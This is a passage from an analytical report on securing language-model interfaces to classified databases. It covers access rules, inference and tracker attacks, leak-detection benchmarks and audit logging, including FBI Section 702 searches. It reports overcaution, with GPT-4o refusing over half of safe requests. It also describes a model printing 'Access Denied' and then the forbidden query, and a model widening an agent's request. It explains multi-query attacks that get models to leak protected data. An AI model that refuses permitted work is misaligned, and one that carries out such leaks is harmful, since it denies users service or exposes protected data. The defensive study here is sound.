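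The checking model also did worse with longer policies. On BIRD, its F1 fell from 0.90 for policies of about 2,700 characters to 0.69 for those of about 22,700. Klisura and colleagues report that false permits, meaning forbidden requests that the system allowed, rose from 5.5% to 33.0%. That is hard to reconcile with the recall of 0.974 they report for long policies, which would mean the system allowed only 2.6% of forbidden requests. Perhaps they calculated one of the figures for the opposite decision. Either way, the checker made many more mistakes with long policies, which an agency with many compartments and roles would have.

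In some failures, Mistral-7B wrote "Access Denied" and then the forbidden query. Software that runs any SQL it finds in the reply would execute that query despite the refusal.

There is little reason to have a model enforce rules about tables and columns. In both studies, an ordinary program compared the reference queries with the policy to decide which requests were forbidden, and the same kind of program can check generated queries. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) places a SQL parser between a language-model agent and the database. The parser lists every table and column in each query, so the check doesn't rely on the agent to report what it used. No sensitive column leaked in nine requests across the departments of a sample company database. This shows the method is workable, but nine requests are far too few to estimate a failure rate.

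A parser can only list the columns that appear in the query's text. If the query calls a stored function, the function may read other tables that don't appear there. The checker should therefore reject any query that calls a function not on an approved list, and any query it can't parse.

A system that reuses stored results can bypass such a checker. In the same trial, the system answered four of the nine requests from results it had saved, without running a new query. On a classified database, a count saved for an operator with Top Secret clearance must not go to one with only Secret clearance, even if both typed the same question. The software should save each result with the authorised view that produced it, and reuse it only for operators with the same view.

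### Rules in the database

The database can apply the rules to every query, whoever or whatever wrote it. For columns, an administrator grants each role the right to read certain ones, and the database refuses any query that uses others. For rows, *Compliance in Databases* (2026) describes how PostgreSQL and SQL Server automatically add a condition to each query. Oracle has a similar feature, which can choose the condition according to who is logged in. For an operator with a Secret clearance, the port query would run as if it ended like this:

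```sql
  AND s.port = 'P'
  AND s.week = 12
  AND s.marking IN ('Confidential', 'Secret');
```

The database adds the last line itself, so the Top Secret sighting stays out of the result even if the model gets any other part of the query wrong.

The idea is much older than language models. Byun's lecture *Access Control by Query Modification* (2004) traces it to a 1974 paper by Michael Stonebraker and Eugene Wong. In one of the lecture's examples, an employee called Smith may see only his own record. If he asks for Jones's salary, the database adds the condition that the name must be Smith. No record can satisfy both conditions, so the query returns nothing.

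Many applications enforced such rules in their own code instead. Rizvi, Mendelzon and colleagues (2004) criticised this approach in *Extending query rewriting techniques for fine-grained access control* as having numerous drawbacks. One is that the programmers of every application have to repeat the rules and may get one wrong. Rules in the database cover every program that connects to it, including any interface the agency adds later.

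The database's row rules don't cover copies outside it, such as the index of stored values, the solved examples and any saved results. An agency could keep the index in the same database and give each entry the marking of its source record, so that the same rules apply.

Column rules can also lead to misleading answers when the system automatically repairs failed queries. If a query uses a forbidden column, the database returns an error, and the model might replace that column with a permitted one. The new query would run but answer a different question. The software should therefore recognise access errors and refuse the request instead of asking the model to try again.

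### Whose rights the query runs under

Database access rules work only if the database can identify the user behind each query. Many applications connect to their database through a single account shared by all users. An interface built this way needs an account with the rights of its most highly cleared operator, or that operator couldn't query all the data they are allowed to see.

Suppose the interface's account may read all five sightings, and an operator with a Secret clearance asks the port question. The database applies its rules to that account and returns 2, a count that includes Cedar's Top Secret sighting. The model wrote the correct query and the database followed its rules, but the operator received information above his or her clearance.

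An interface that runs all queries through one powerful account gives every user that account's rights, even if nobody intends any harm. Security engineers call this the confused-deputy problem. The deputy is a program that acts for people who have fewer rights than it does. It is confused when it uses its own rights for a request that it should carry out with theirs.

The remedy is to run each query under the operator's identity, including database probes and other queries that nobody typed. The agency can give every operator a database account, or the software can log in with few rights and pass on the operator's verified identity before each query. Byun describes how Oracle supports this. When a user logs in, a program written by the administrator looks up the user's details and stores them with the session. Those details then determine which condition the row rules add.

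Several mistakes can undo this protection. If the model could write a command that changes the session's identity, the protection would again depend on the model, so for questions the software should accept only a single SELECT statement and no functions that change the session. Applications often reuse connections, so the software must set the identity for each request, or one operator may get the previous operator's rights. In PostgreSQL, row rules don't apply to a table's owner by default, and a view normally reads its tables with the rights of the view's owner, so querying a view could return rows that the operator couldn't read directly.

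When every query runs under the operator's own identity, the operator can get only the data they could already have retrieved by writing SQL. That may still be more than the agency expects. An operator who can't write SQL may have held broad access rights for years without being able to use them, and the interface makes them usable. An agency should review those rights before it switches the interface on.

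### Records of different levels in one prompt

The rules so far control who may read a record, but classified systems also have to control where the information goes afterwards. Ramakrishnan and Gehrke explain in *Introduction to DB Security* that permissions managed by users aren't enough, because a cleared person may run a program that, without their knowledge, copies secret data to a table that others may read. Under mandatory access control, the system labels data and users and applies rules that users can't change. They add that most commercial databases did not support mandatory access control, although special versions did, for example for military use.

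The best-known set of such rules is the Bell–LaPadula model, developed for the US Air Force in the 1970s. It has two main rules:

- **No reading up:** a person or program may read a record only if its own label is at least as high as the record's.
- **No writing down:** a person or program may write to a file, table or screen only if the label there is at least as high as its own.

A label consists of a level and a set of compartments. One label is at least as high as another if its level is the same or higher and it includes all of the other's compartments.

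The rule against writing down matters most for a language model. Everything in the prompt can affect the output, and nobody can reliably trace which records affected which words, so the safe assumption is that the output contains information from all of them. Its label must include the highest level and every compartment found in the prompt. If the prompt holds a Secret record from compartment X and a Top Secret record from compartment Y, the answer is Top Secret with both compartments. Only someone admitted to both compartments may read it, even though neither record alone requires both.

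For the port question, suppose a database probe with too many access rights puts Cedar's sighting into the prompt. Whatever the model then writes counts as Top Secret, even if it doesn't mention Cedar. The software must not show it to a Secret-cleared operator or save it in a Secret log. Telling the model to leave out anything Top Secret doesn't solve this, because the protection would again depend on the model.

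The software has to filter records before it builds the prompt. Each operator needs a separate context, and the interface must not carry memory from one operator's conversation to another's unless both are authorised to see the same records. The software also has to filter by the level of the network. A person with a Top Secret clearance who works on SIPRNet, the Secret network, should get only Secret records, because the answer appears on a Secret screen.

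A model can reproduce parts of the data it was trained on, so an agency should treat a model fine-tuned on Top Secret records as Top Secret. To serve Secret-cleared operators as well, the agency could fine-tune on Secret records only, or keep a separate model for each level. Compartments make this harder, since a model trained on records from ten compartments would be available only to people admitted to all ten.

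These rules inconvenience honest users. An operator in a Top Secret session who notices a mistake in Birch's Secret sighting can't correct it without opening a Secret session, because the rules forbid writing down to a lower level. Passing an answer to a lower level requires a person with the authority to review and downgrade it. The rules also don't settle what an operator may infer by combining several permitted answers.

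### The port question with a Secret clearance

Suppose the agency has done all this correctly. An operator with a Secret clearance asks how many foreign tankers were in port P this week, and the database runs the query over the four Secret sightings. The table compares the correct query with four faulty ones.

| Query | All five sightings | The four Secret sightings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1 |
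| Counts sightings instead of ships | 3 | 2 |
| Counts days instead of ships | 3 | 2 |
| No condition on the flag | 3 | 2 |
| No condition on the type | 3 | 2 |

The correct query returns 1, because Birch is the only foreign tanker in the Secret sightings. Each faulty query returns 2, which happens to be the true number of foreign tankers in the full data. The query that counts sightings leaves out Cedar and counts Birch twice, so its two errors cancel.

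"Correct" therefore needs a slightly different definition on a database with access rules. Write D(u) for the authorised view of operator u. The generated query Y and the reference query R should return the same result on that view:

```
Y(D(u)) = R(D(u))
```

By this definition, the correct answer is 1, not 2, even though 2 tankers were in port. A tester who checked the operator's answers against the full database would mark the correct query wrong and all four faulty queries right.

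Filtering can mask a wrong query in other ways. A colleague with a Top Secret clearance who runs the correct query gets 2, which seems to confirm the first operator's faulty answer if the two compare results. The automatic check that the count can't exceed the two foreign tankers in the vessels table rejects a result of 3 but accepts 2.

A correctly restricted answer can also mislead. As *Strong and Provably Secure Database Access Control* explains, mechanisms in the Truman model silently restrict the result when a query goes beyond the user's rights, while those in the non-Truman model either accept a query unchanged or reject it. Row-level security follows the Truman model. Byun gives the example of a student who may see only her own grades. If she asks for the average grade of all students, the database returns the average of her own grades without telling her. A University of Washington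 lecture says this model gives "sometimes misleading results".

Under the non-Truman model, the database accepts a query only if the user's authorised view is enough to answer it exactly. In the strictest version, the view must be enough in every possible state of the database. The port query fails that test for a Secret-cleared operator, because a Top Secret sighting is always possible. The database would reject the query every week, whether or not such a sighting existed, so the rejection would reveal nothing about Cedar. However, the operator would get no count at all.

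The query would pass if it asked only about sightings marked Secret or lower. This suggests a practical compromise, which is to keep row-level security and have a program add the limit to every answer:

```
Tankers with a foreign flag sighted in port P, week 12,
in records up to Secret: 1
```

The wording is the same whether or not more highly classified records exist, so it doesn't disclose Cedar. The operator can see from it that 1 may not be the full count. It won't show that a count of 2 is wrong, but a list of the rows the query counted could.

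## What permitted answers reveal in combination

The access rules described so far apply to one query at a time. An operator can obey all of them and still work out a protected fact by comparing several permitted answers. Database researchers call this inference. Aggregation is a related problem in which a collection of records is more sensitive than any single record in it.

### The missing ship

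Suppose the naval staff tells everyone with a Secret clearance that four vessels were in port P in week 12. An operator with that clearance asks the interface for their names. Row-level security removes the Top Secret sighting, and the database returns Alder, Birch and Dogwood:

```
4 vessels in the released total − 3 on the list = 1 hidden vessel
```

The operator now knows that the port had a vessel whose sighting they are not allowed to see. The vessels table has only four ships, so the missing one is almost certainly Cedar. In a table of 400 ships, the operator would need more totals to identify it. A total of three tankers would show that the hidden ship is a tanker, since the list of permitted sightings has only two, and a total of two vessels on Wednesday would show the day it was sighted.

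Every query in this example is correct and complies with the access rules. The leak comes from the total, which somebody computed from all five sightings and released at a lower level.

Permitted answers can reveal more together than they do separately, even without any arithmetic. One sighting of Birch may be only Secret, but a year of sightings shows which ports the navy watches and on which days it doesn't. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an association that meets the standard for classification and that no single item reveals. Row-level security can't enforce such a decision because it compares each row's marking with the operator's clearance separately. Capping the rows per request doesn't help much either, since an operator can ask for one month at a time.

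### Whether to say that something is missing

An operator who is planning a patrol around port P would want to know that the list of three ships is incomplete. The interface could handle this in several ways:

| Message under the list | What the operator learns |
|---|---|
| "One record withheld", shown only when true | A hidden sighting exists |
| None | Nothing, so the operator may take the list as complete |
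| "Records up to Secret only", shown every time | The list may be incomplete |

The constant message is the same compromise as the limit printed with every count in the previous section, but operators who see it under every answer will probably stop reading it. Better wording can't solve this, because a message that warns the operator about week 12 in particular has to differ from the message for a week with no hidden ships, and that difference reveals that week 12 has hidden ships.

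Refusals can leak information in the same way. If the interface withholds a total only when it exceeds the number of ships on the Secret list, the operator can infer from a refusal that at least one ship is hidden. The interface should therefore decide whether to refuse using only information the operator already has, such as the question and the earlier answers.

The staff could instead compute the released total from Secret records only, which gives three. That closes the gap but gives the wrong number to planners who rely on the total.

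### Limits on totals

An agency may want planners to have accurate totals without seeing the records behind them. Researchers call a database that works this way a statistical database, and they were studying its weaknesses in the 1970s, partly because census offices and hospitals had the same problem.

The simplest defence is a minimum group size. Suppose 100 ships visited port P in a quarter, and the database answers a count only if it covers at least 5 of them, so it refuses to count the ships named Cedar. It must also refuse counts that cover more than 95, or an operator could count all the ships except Cedar and subtract the result from 100.

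Even with both limits, an operator can get the answer by padding the question with a larger group:

| Ships counted | Answer |
|---|---|
| Home flag, or named Cedar | 41 |
| Not home flag, or named Cedar | 60 |
| Home flag | 40 |
| Not home flag | 60 |

The first two counts add up to 101 and the last two to 100. The difference is 1, so Cedar was in port. If it hadn't been, both sums would be the same. In *The Tracker* (1979), Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz called the padding condition a tracker. For a protected group C and a tracker T, the general formula is:

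```
count(C) = count(C or T) + count(C or not T) − count(T) − count(not T)
```

This method works because the first two counts include each member of C twice and every other ship once. With a minimum group size of k among n ships, any condition that covers between 2k and n − 2k ships can serve as a tracker. Here that range is 10 to 90 ships, so trackers are easy to find. The same method works for sums, so it could also reveal Cedar's cargo.

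A database can block this attack by refusing any query that overlaps too much with an earlier one. The first and third counts in the table, for example, share 40 ships. If every query must cover at least k ships and no two may share more than r, an operator needs at least 1 + (k − 1)/r queries to isolate one ship, because each query after the first can cancel out at most r of the other ships in the first. With k = 5 and r = 1, the minimum is five queries, which is very little protection.

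Overlap limits also block legitimate work. An operator who counts this week's tankers and then asks about the last two weeks can be refused, because the two questions overlap heavily. Two operators can also evade the limit by dividing the questions between them, unless the database applies it to all users' queries combined.

### Noise and a privacy budget

Another defence adds a small random number to each total. Differential privacy is the best-known version. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ only in one ship's records, and let M be the program that produces the noisy answer. For every set S of possible answers, the program must satisfy:

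```
Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S]
```

A smaller ε gives more protection. At ε = 0.5, any answer is at most 1.65 times as likely with Cedar's records in the database as without them, so one answer is only weak evidence about Cedar.

At ε = 0.5, the standard method adds noise that moves a count up or down by an average of 2. This hardly matters for a total of 3,000 vehicles, but it makes a count of four ships useless. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) also object in *SAFENLIDB* that noise makes natural-language interfaces less accurate.

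An operator could also ask the same question 100 times and average the answers, which would usually bring the error below half a ship. The database therefore needs a privacy budget, a limit on the sum of the ε values across all its answers. With a budget of 1, it can answer two questions at ε = 0.5, or ten at ε = 0.1 with noise that averages 10 ships. When the budget runs out, it has to stop answering new questions about those records. A staff that asks hundreds of questions a day would use up the budget almost at once, so this method suits a few planned statistics better than an open interface.

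### Cover records

Multilevel databases, which hold records at several classification levels, can store different versions of the same fact. This is called polyinstantiation. Dorothy Denning, Teresa Lunt and colleagues used it in SeaView, a 1980s database design.

It solves a problem with adding records. Suppose the database allows one location per ship per week, and a clerk with a Secret clearance tries to enter one for Cedar. If the database rejects the entry as a duplicate, the clerk learns that a hidden record exists. A multilevel database accepts the entry and treats the marking as part of what identifies the record:

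| vessel | port | week | marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | P | 12 | Top Secret |
| Cedar | Q | 12 | Secret |

An agency can also enter the lower version on purpose, as a cover record, so that operators with a Secret clearance see Cedar listed in port Q and don't wonder about a missing entry.

However, those operators may act on a false location. The cover story also has to agree with everything else they can see, including fuel deliveries to port Q and the released total for port P, since a total of four still exposes the missing ship.

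Cover records can also cause errors in generated queries. An operator with a Top Secret clearance can see both versions, so a query that counts ships by port will count Cedar in both P and Q unless it includes a condition that keeps only the most highly classified version for each ship. A model could easily omit this condition, so it is safer to build it into a view that the model queries instead of the table.

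An operator with a Secret clearance can receive an answer that the agency intended to be false, even when the interface translates the question correctly, returns an accurate result and describes that result faithfully.

### What a language interface changes

These attacks are older than language models, but they used to take some effort. An operator who couldn't write SQL had to ask a specialist for each count, and the specialist might have wondered why anyone wanted the number of ships that fly the home flag or are named Cedar. With a language interface, the same operator can ask dozens of questions in an hour.

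With the earlier answers in the prompt, the operator only has to ask "Which ones are left?" Even without that question, a model whose context contains the released total and the list of three ships may add that one vessel is unaccounted for and suggest Cedar. Every record in the prompt was Secret, so a rule that gives the answer the highest marking in the prompt would label this addition Secret too.

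Klisura and colleagues argue that permissions for generative systems must limit what a system can infer or produce, as well as which data it returns. They also mention earlier research in which models leaked schema information, which may itself be classified.

The access controls from the previous section mostly don't address this. For example, Miyamoto and colleagues guarantee that no single query breaks the column policy, but this doesn't cover combinations of queries.

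### Training a model to notice

The 2024 benchmark SecureSQL tests whether language models can recognise requests that would leak protected data. According to Liu, Chen and colleagues, it was the first public benchmark of this kind for natural-language interfaces. It has 932 cases from 34 fields, built on Spider and BIRD. Each database has written restrictions, with an average of 2.6 per database. The cases include direct requests, inference and the use of prior knowledge.

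SecureSQL covers only single exchanges, so Liu, Chen and colleagues built ShieldSQL, which has 540 conversations and nine attack patterns. In one example, a user may see students' names or their learning disabilities, but not both together. The user can get around this with a "complement query", asking for all the students and then for those without a disability.

SafeNLIDB is a model trained as a defence. It receives the schema, the restrictions, the earlier questions with their SQL, and the new question. It first judges whether an answer would leak protected data, then either refuses or writes the query.

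To make training data, a language model wrote sequences of queries that leak information only in combination, and harmless versions with a critical query changed. It then turned the queries into ordinary questions and wrote out the reasoning for both the safety judgement and the SQL. The model trained on these examples generated several answers to each case, and a second round of training taught it to prefer answers with the right judgement and query.

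The table shows how often each system judged correctly whether a request was safe. Guessing would score about 50%.

| System | SecureSQL | ShieldSQL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 54.9% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 8B with SafeNLIDB | 64.4% | 84.6% |
| GPT-4o | 60.2% | 79.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.6% | 79.4% |
| Fixed rules applied to the correct SQL | 37.1% | 60.2% |

The training clearly helped the small model, which matters for closed networks. But ShieldSQL favours SafeNLIDB because it came from the same process as the training data. On SecureSQL, which other researchers built, SafeNLIDB's lead over DeepSeek-V3 is 2.8 points and could easily be due to chance. The general models are also old, and current ones may do better.

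Some systems scored about 50% by giving nearly the same verdict every time. On SecureSQL, CodeLlama-34B recognised at least 93% of the leaks in every category but accepted fewer than one in ten safe requests. Qwen2.5-7B accepted most of the safe requests and missed at least 85% of the leaks. GPT-4o refused more than half of SecureSQL's safe requests. On ShieldSQL, it caught 92% of the complement queries but only half of the cases where totals revealed the secret, the pattern closest to the port example.

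Liu, Chen and colleagues also computed a score that accounts for the accuracy of the SQL and penalises both leaks and needless refusals. It was negative for every system they scored. On ShieldSQL, SafeNLIDB got −13.8 and GPT-4o-mini −14.2, so SafeNLIDB's advantage nearly disappears when the query must also be correct.

A checker that misjudges about one conversation in seven could alert a security officer to suspicious sessions, but it is too unreliable to enforce a rule. It also needs written restrictions, which may themselves be sensitive. For example, an instruction not to reveal that Cedar was in port P is Top Secret, so it can't appear in the prompt of a Secret session. Such a checker is therefore better suited to general rules, such as a ban on combining two columns.

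### Who marks a generated answer

When a model summarises several classified records, American rules give a person the job of deciding how to mark the summary. Under the 2009 order, anyone who summarises classified material may apply markings taken from the sources, a process called derivative classification. That person must be identifiable on the document, list the sources, apply the longest period of classification among them and receive training at least every two years.

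The federal regulation in eCFR's *Identification and Markings* requires users who build a document from database query results to mark it themselves. In March 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office told agencies that the existing order and regulations apply in full to AI systems (ISOO, 2026). Its notice sets no separate rule for a model's output. An operator who copies a generated summary into a report therefore seems to be responsible for marking it, even without having seen the records behind it.

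The result on the screen needs a marking too. If the software can determine the correct marking, it must display it. Otherwise, under the eCFR text, the result defaults to the highest level of information in the database and carries a warning not to use the content as a source for derivative classification. On the port database, a list of three Secret sightings would then be marked Top Secret, and the operator couldn't rely on it to mark a report. An agency therefore has good reason to compute the marking for each answer.

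When a query returns a list, the software can show the marking of each row. A count returns only a number, so the query must also find the highest marking among the records it counted. A model might write `MAX(marking)` for this, but a database compares text alphabetically. "Unclassified" comes after "Top Secret", so a count of records at both levels would be marked unclassified. It is safer for a fixed program to find the highest marking from a numbered list of levels.

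Because of aggregation, a summary may need a higher marking than any of its sources. Three Secret paragraphs may together reveal something Top Secret. A classification guide, which sets out what an agency protects and at what level, may cover the combination. If it doesn't, the decision belongs to an official with original classification authority, the power to classify information for the first time. The software can help by sending such an official summaries that combine certain subjects.

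### The Pentagon's classification pilot

The Pentagon has begun to automate some of these decisions. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* describes a memo of 5 October 2026 in which Deputy Secretary Feinberg ordered a small deployment within 180 days. It will use the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools from the Air Force, to classify and declassify documents and data. The under secretary for intelligence and security will oversee the pilot.

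If it succeeds, ACME will become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions. Lawrence's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that hundreds of officials now make these decisions with outdated programs, which leads to frequent errors and over-classification. There is also a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. The department did not immediately say which AI models it would use. By late November, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) was reporting a rollout.

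Neither Lawrence nor ExecutiveGov mentions answers that a model writes from query results, so the pilot may not cover them. A single reference would still be useful, because the interface could look up whether a combination of facts has its own classification. The reference would need strict access rules, because it would compile what the department considers secret.

Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce errors in marking but could also spread them faster. An adversary may also be able to piece together a secret from separately declassified items, and faster decisions could increase that risk by letting the department release more of them. A system that reviews each document separately could release the total of four ships one day and the list of three the next, with a sound reason for each decision.

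## What to log, and what counts as a query

Suppose an operator with a Secret clearance asks how many foreign tankers were in port P this week, reads "2" and sends a patrol to look for them. The correct answer was 1, counting only the records this operator is allowed to see. An investigator who later wants to know what went wrong has to work from the audit record, which stores who asked what and why, what the database executed, and what it returned.

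### What an investigator would need

For this request, a full audit record could look like this:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Operator, role and access | analyst 4417, port analyst, Secret clearance, SIPRNet, 20 March, 09:42 |
| Original words | "How many foreign tankers were in port P this week?" |
| Stated purpose | planning a patrol |
| Model and prompt | model version, settings, full text of each prompt |
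| Definitions and schema | "foreign" = foreign flag (version 7); schema version 31 |
| Queries generated | 24 candidates: 15 without DISTINCT, 9 with it |
| Queries executed | all 24, and two probes of the vessels table |
| Rows returned | a count of 2, from Birch on Monday and Birch on Tuesday |
| Answer shown | "Two foreign tankers were in port P this week." |
| Edits and approvals | none |

The investigator can see from this record that the database counted Birch twice. The record also shows that nine of the 24 candidates returned 1 and were rejected, a warning that the interface didn't pass on. The version numbers matter because definitions change, and a query that was right in March may look wrong to someone who reads it in June.

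Most databases can log every statement they execute, but the SQL is only the model's interpretation of the request, so that log alone can't show what the operator intended. Here it would contain `COUNT(v.name)`, which counts sightings and is a mistake only if the operator wanted to count ships. If the interface runs every query through one shared account, the log won't identify the operator either.

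The chat log has the operator's words and the answer, but not the records the system read. In the QueryIQ example, the model turned an agent's simple question about a phone number into a search for a suspect's full profile. Comparing the chat log with the SQL log shows that the model widened the request. With only the SQL log, an investigator might suspect the agent of snooping, and the chat log alone might not show how far the search went.

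To connect the logs, the software can give each request a number and attach it to every prompt, query, result and approval that follows. It also has to store the operator's access rights at the time of the request. When row-level security adds a condition on the classification marking, the database's log usually contains the statement as it arrived, without that condition. If the operator later gains a Top Secret clearance, the same statement will return different rows.

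### Why running the model again is not enough

An agency that logs only the question to save space may not be able to reproduce a faulty query by running the model again, because a model normally picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability. If the correct query needs `DISTINCT` and the model gives it a probability of 0.6, the model leaves the word out in about 40% of attempts, so a single rerun is more likely to produce the correct query than to repeat the fault.

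Developers can make the model always take the most probable token, but its output may still vary between runs. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can affect the last digit. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order when handling other requests at the same time. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and all later tokens depend on that choice.

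The inputs also change. "This week" now refers to another week, the index of stored values has new entries, and the agency may have replaced the model, as the Pentagon reportedly did for Maven in 2026. The audit record must therefore contain the query the model originally wrote. Rerunning the model still helps measure how common a fault is. If 40 of 100 attempts leave out DISTINCT, other operators have probably received wrong counts too.

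SQL is more predictable, but rerunning a stored query gives the same result only if the data hasn't changed. An explanation of the FBI's search figures, quoted in The Record, notes that a search may find nothing the first time and return content later because agencies keep collecting communications. The agency can save the rows each query returns, but this makes another copy of the classified data. Or it can have the database keep old versions of its rows, so that an auditor can run the query on the data as it stood at 09:42 on 20 March.

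### Protecting the record

An administrator who can edit the log could delete a search that should not have happened. Tamper-evident storage doesn't prevent this, but it lets others detect it. A common method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character of the text gives a completely different fingerprint. The fingerprint of each record also covers the one before it:

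```
h(n) = H( h(n−1), record n )
```

Here H is the hash function and h(n) is the fingerprint of record n. If someone changes record 2, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither do those of the records after it. An administrator with full control could recalculate all of them, so the agency regularly sends the latest fingerprint to someone outside the administrators' control, such as an inspector general. The altered log would end in a different fingerprint from the one already sent.

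This protects records only after the next deposit, so an agency that deposits fingerprints once a week leaves up to a week of records unprotected. It also cannot show that a record was accurate when the software wrote it, or reveal a search that the software never logged.

The log is itself classified and needs at least the highest marking found in its prompts and results. A prompt can be sensitive even if the query returns nothing. "Was Cedar in port P on Wednesday?" could reveal a Top Secret fact, so software that marks a log entry only by the rows returned may mark it too low. The log as a whole reveals even more, because it shows which ports and ships the navy is asking about.

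An auditor needs the clearance and compartments for everything in the log entries under review, and few people may have them all. The agency could keep each entry's content at its own classification level and give auditors a separate index with only the request numbers, times and fingerprints. They could then check that none are missing without reading the entries. However, a burst of requests in the index might reveal that an operation is under way, so the agency may have to classify the index too.

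### What the general rules require

The main American catalogue of security controls is Special Publication 800-53 from NIST, the US standards institute. Its audit controls require an agency to decide which events to log. Each record must establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome and who or what was involved. Other controls protect the log from changes and unauthorised access. A separate instruction, CNSSI 1253, applies the catalogue to national security systems. The intelligence agencies have their own standard, ICS 500-27, on collecting and sharing audit data, partly to help find insiders who misuse their access.

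A log entry for the port query could meet NIST's list of contents by recording that analyst 4417 ran a SELECT on the sightings table from a certain machine at 09:42 and that it succeeded. It would not need to include the operator's question, the purpose or the model version. These are logged only if an agency chooses to add them.

A 2024 law sets a more specific rule for the FBI's searches of certain intercepted communications. The FBI must record the search term, the date, who ran the search and a written statement of the facts that justify it. The statement covers the search's purpose, which NIST's list leaves out, but the rule applies only to searches that the FBI recognises as queries.

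### The FBI's searches of Section 702 data

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) let US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect that message too. FBI staff can then search the data for an American's name, phone number or email address, which officials call a US-person query. They used conventional search tools for this, not language models.

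The most detailed public account is the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025). A lawful query must be intended to find foreign intelligence, be based on specific facts that make it likely to find some, and avoid retrieving unnecessary information. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, reviews these rules every year.

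Until 2021, the FBI's systems included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out. Witnesses told the inspector general's office that the FBI had chosen this default so staff would be less likely to miss a threat. But many users broke the rules without knowing that they were searching this data. The systems also allowed batch jobs, in which one action and one justification covered many search terms. One improper batch job covered more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

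In June and August 2021, the FBI changed its two main search systems so that users had to opt in. It also began requiring a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more queries, and later for all batches. The reported number of US-person queries then fell sharply. The table combines the inspector general's figures, the earlier totals in Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, and the 2025 count from *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet.

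| Year | Earlier method: all searches | Later method: repeats removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | not given | 852,894 |
| 2021 | up to 3.4 million | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | about 200,000 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | not given | 57,094 |
| 2024 | not given | 5,518 |
| 2025 | not given | 7,413 |

The later method counts a search once even if staff run it several times. According to Just Security, the resulting count is closer to the number of Americans searched for than to the number of searches. The two columns therefore aren't comparable, although Just Security compares them to calculate a 97.5% fall from more than 200,000.

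Even within one column, 2021 is a poor starting point, because most of that year's increase came from batch jobs for a single investigation into foreign attempts to break into American infrastructure. The count fell by 86% from 2020 to 2022, compared with 96% from 2021 to 2022. The change of default probably explains much of both falls, since many earlier searches had been accidental. But the batch rule started at about the same time, so the figures don't show how much each change contributed.

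### The filter that nobody counted

The FBI's main search system had an "advanced filter". After opening a foreign target's communications, a user could choose someone from a list of people in contact with the target and see only the messages involving that person.

Suppose an analyst opens 500 messages to and from a foreign target, then selects an American from the list and sees 12 of those messages. All 12 were among the 500, so the analyst has gained access to nothing new, which may be why the FBI didn't treat the step as a query. But the analyst's question has changed from "What is this foreigner saying?" to "What did this American say to the foreigner?" The law defines a query as "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" communications, with no exception for a search within earlier results.

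The Justice Department's National Security Division, whose lawyers audit the FBI's searches, learned of the filter in August 2024. It informed the court and eventually concluded that using the filter was a query. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reports that the system had not been set up to record uses of the filter or to ask for approval and a justification. Nobody could therefore count or audit past uses. The division assessed that "most, but not necessarily all" of them would have met the legal standard if the original query did, because the filter only narrowed the results.

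The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025, changed the system to record each use as a query and show the usual prompts, and then switched the filter back on later that year.

### Compliance figures and the missing searches

The National Security Division reviewed about 9,089 US-person queries from the year after the 2024 law took effect and found 127 that broke the rules. The inspector general's compliance rate of 98.6% comes from those counts. The rate in the government's fact sheet is 98.9%. Both figures rest on the division's reviews, and the inspector general's office didn't recheck individual queries, so the two figures don't independently confirm each other.

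Of the 127, 68 failed the legal standard itself:

| Why the query failed the standard | Number |
|---|---|
| Typing error in the search term | 37 |
| Missing limits, such as a restriction to one type of case | 13 |
| Not enough facts to justify the search | 18 |

A typing error counts as a violation because the FBI has no facts that justify a search for the mistyped name or number. For 12 of the 13 queries with missing limits, a lawyer had approved a search with limits and the user then ran it without them. The typing errors resemble a wrong stored value in text-to-SQL, and the missing limits resemble a missing condition. A language model that makes either mistake could turn an approved search into an unlawful one without the operator noticing.

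Just Security rightly objects that the compliance rate leaves out every search made with the filter. The filter was on for at least several months of the year that the inspector general studied, and its users probably had neither the approval nor the written justification that the law required for searches about Americans. If analysts had used it for 2,000 such searches, counting them would have lowered the rate from 98.6% to 81%. No one knows the real number, so this example only illustrates how sensitive the rate is to the omission.

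The missing searches affect the yearly counts too. The reporting year runs from December to November, so the filter was in use during at least part of both the 2024 and 2025 periods. It is unclear how long the FBI had used it before August 2024. Just Security therefore calls the true totals unknown. The evidence still supports a real improvement in recorded searches, though it is little help in judging the rest. The large fall in 2022 came after a change that removed accidental searches, and the lawyers found far fewer serious violations among the queries they could see.

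Some errors also come from mislabelled queries. The approval rules apply only if the user marks a query as being about an American. In 2021, the lawyers found more than 60,000 wrongly labelled queries, and over 90% of them were about Americans but marked as something else. In samples from the year after the 2024 law, 66 queries were mislabelled this way, or 0.6% of those marked as not about Americans. One person working from outdated guidance caused 37 of the 66.

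### Whether the checks discourage proper searches

By 2025, a lawyer had to approve each US-person query in advance, and two offices audited it afterwards. FBI and Justice Department witnesses told the inspector general's office that the paperwork, the fear of discipline and "audit fatigue" might be keeping staff from running searches they should run.

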